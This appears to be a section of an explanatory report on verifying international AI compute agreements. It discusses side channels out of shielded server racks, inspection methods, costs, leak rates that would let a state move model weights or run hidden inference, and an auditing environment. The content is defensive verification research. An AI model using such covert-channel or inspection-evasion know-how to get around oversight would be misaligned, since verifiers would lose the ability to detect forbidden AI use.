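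The other barriers are mostly simple. Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibrations from passing between racks. Letting the cooling water fall through air into a tank stops sound from travelling along it, and grounding the water stops electrical signals. A converter controlled by the verifier can turn light in the optical fibres into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the colour or polarisation of the light. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills up through the floor.

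All of this equipment is in a building the prover owns, so it has to be guarded. In the working draft, Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, the people who enter and the devices they touch. The radio and sound sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check the optical parts, the sensors and any seals at random, working in mixed teams whose members watch one another.

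Inspections can vary in thoroughness. Inspectors can test an enclosure by turning on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. Opening a server interrupts its work but can expose an undeclared disk or an ultrasonic transmitter, which a server does not need. X-rays can show whether a component differs from a known good one. The most thorough method is to take hardware to a laboratory and search it destructively, though the prover would first have to be sure that the hardware held no secrets. MIRI says it has only an intuition that a capable agency would find what a state had hidden.

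Getting caught is also a weaker deterrent for some channels than for others. A prover could hardly explain away an ultrasonic transmitter inside a server. But the experiments with unmodified computers used only ordinary activity, such as memory accesses and changes in processor load, and a prover could claim that a suspicious pattern came from the workload. This is a good reason to start with radio signals from standard parts and signals in power lines, as MIRI recommends when time is short.

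### What it would cost

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. The estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide. It is based on three weeks of reading and calculation, and nobody has built the system. The cost of the power filters is the most uncertain part, because manufacturers now make them to order and largely by hand.

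A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would need about 350 such units, so the materials would cost between $12 million and $52 million. That is 14 to 60 times Cankaya's estimate for the gateway's parts, but small compared with the roughly $11 billion the racks would cost.

Training clusters would cost more because a unit used for large training runs would need hundreds of light converters, while an inference unit needs only a handful. MIRI estimates that the converters would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. Even 1% would be $320,000 for eight racks, more than twice the upper estimate for everything else.

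The estimate also excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks to search them would cost up to $40 million, about as much as shielding the whole site. Ten racks are a small sample. Inspectors who always recognised hidden equipment would have a 65% chance of finding some if the prover had put it in one rack in ten, but less than a 10% chance if it was in one rack in 100. Opening many servers without destroying them is probably a better use of the money, at least until something looks suspicious.

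### Are a few kilobits per second tolerable?

MIRI accepts leaks of several kilobits per second because this makes the defences far cheaper. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each contains 560 billion bits, so moving it in or out at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three and a half years. Training across several sites would also be impractical at that rate. Even the 100 gigabytes that machines exchanged in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's low-communication training test would take five years to send.

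The table compares this rate with the 10 bits per second measured at the floor's electrical panel and with the total for 350 units that each leak 5 kilobits per second.

| What the prover sends | Size in bits | 10 bit/s | 5 kbit/s | 1.75 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 26 seconds | 0.05 seconds | under a millisecond |
| One page of text | 24,000 | 40 minutes | 5 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
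| A plan of 100 pages | 2.4 million | 3 days | 8 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| Fine-tuning additions (20 million weights at 16 bits) | 320 million | 1 year | 18 hours | 3 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits | 560 billion | 1,800 years | 3.5 years | 4 days |

The last column is a problem for MIRI's argument. The survey sets its limit for each rack or group of racks, but a large data centre has hundreds of them. If the prover could use all the channels at once and send a different part of the model through each, the three and a half years would become four days. This is a worst case, because the signals would also have to get out of the building and past its guards. The parties still need a limit for the whole site as well as for each enclosure.

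At 17 bits per token, a channel of 5 kilobits per second from a single enclosure can carry almost 300 tokens of text a second, or 25 million a day. MIRI calls such a rate "borderline useless" for hidden inference distributed over several groups of machines. But it also notes that one modern rack can hold more than two copies of the largest frontier models. A model that fits in one rack would need the channel only to exchange text with its user.

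Getting a forbidden model into the rack would be difficult over such a slow link, and regular memory wipes would make it harder. But a prover who wants to use an approved model for a forbidden purpose already has the model in the rack. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one GPU can produce 2,000 tokens a second, so producing 300 would take up a small part of its capacity. Power meters and accounting of the cluster's capacity are unlikely to detect such a small load.

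A slow link would also be enough to send out the result of a large hidden job if that result fits on one page, so the verifier still has to look for such jobs inside the cluster.

A few kilobits per second is therefore a reasonable limit for stopping the prover from moving large models or spreading a training run over several sites, but not for stopping every forbidden use. In the draft, Cankaya leaves open how much cheating would matter and asks readers for help with the question. The limit also makes sense only if the other routes are comparably slow. In the worst case calculated by Cankaya and colleagues, a prover could hide 40 megabits per second in the model's answers, and would then have little need to send data by radio.

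### The auditing environment

A leak of the same few kilobits per second would be disastrous in the auditing environment, because it would reveal the prover's secrets to the verifier. In the main cluster, the prover already has those secrets.

Suppose the parties let the verdicts that leave the facility report at most three faults a day, which could reveal at most 32 bits a day. A side channel of 1 kilobit per second would leak as much in one second as the verdicts could in a month. To limit a radio channel with 1 gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kilobit per second, the signal would have to be 62 dB below the noise. To limit it to 32 bits a day, the signal would have to be 126 dB below the noise. An enclosure that weakens signals by 100 dB would not achieve this if the signal inside was as strong as the noise outside.

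Channels that MIRI can ignore in the main cluster also become dangerous. The magnetic signal that crossed a metal cage at 40 bits per second could carry a 256-bit key in about six seconds. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of isolated cryptocurrency wallets, concludes that magnetic signals could leak a private key from inside a metal cage within minutes, and that signals in power lines could do so in seconds or minutes. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to supply the auditing environment with power securely.

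The facility is small enough for the prover to use defences that would be too expensive for a whole data centre. The prover also controls the surroundings and wants the isolation to work. A hidden transmitter in one of the verifier's machines needs a receiver nearby, and the prover can keep people and equipment well away from the room. The prover has no such incentive to keep receivers away from its main cluster.

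### Shielded rooms and AI security standards

According to *Side Channels*, NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year from the 1960s onwards on shielding to stop equipment from leaking signals, and people realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. Governments then moved to a cheaper system of zones based on how far away an eavesdropper has to be. The table compares these zones with rules for secure rooms and with SL5, a proposed standard for protecting AI against the most capable states.

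| Standard | Main threat | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| NATO zones | Eavesdroppers 1, 20, 120 or 1,200 metres away | Limits on emissions, with the most sensitive equipment furthest from the perimeter |
| Secure rooms for top-secret material (SCIFs) | Bugs and eavesdroppers | Physical security, soundproofing and regular searches, with radio shielding if the threat justifies it |
| NSA 94-106 | Signals that escape from a room | Shielded enclosures |
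| SL5 (proposed) | State attackers, including those who tamper with components | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of components, among other controls |

The older standards mainly cover what leaves a room, while the SL5 controls that MIRI cites cover what enters it, which matters at least as much when a state might have planted a transmitter in a server. An auditing environment needs both kinds of control. It also fits the situation that all these standards assume, because it is small and its owner wants to protect what is inside.

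They fit the main cluster less well because its owner may be sending the signals. The zones, for example, would not help against a prover who can put a receiver in the next room. Cankaya also considers traditional secure rooms unsuitable for mass deployment, since they aim for almost no leakage and rely on parts made in small numbers. A main cluster needs something cheaper that tolerates small leaks, and no published standard for that exists yet.

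Shielded walls also don't help much if the builder can't be trusted. *Side Channels* notes that the United States had to abandon a new embassy building in Moscow after finding many microphones in its structure. Britain's counterintelligence service rebuilt a large part of its new headquarters, at a cost of about $50 million, because one employee of a contractor had once had links to the Provisional IRA. MIRI concedes that inspectors can check standard server parts more easily than the structure of a building. The prover or its contractors built most existing data centres long before any verifier arrived.
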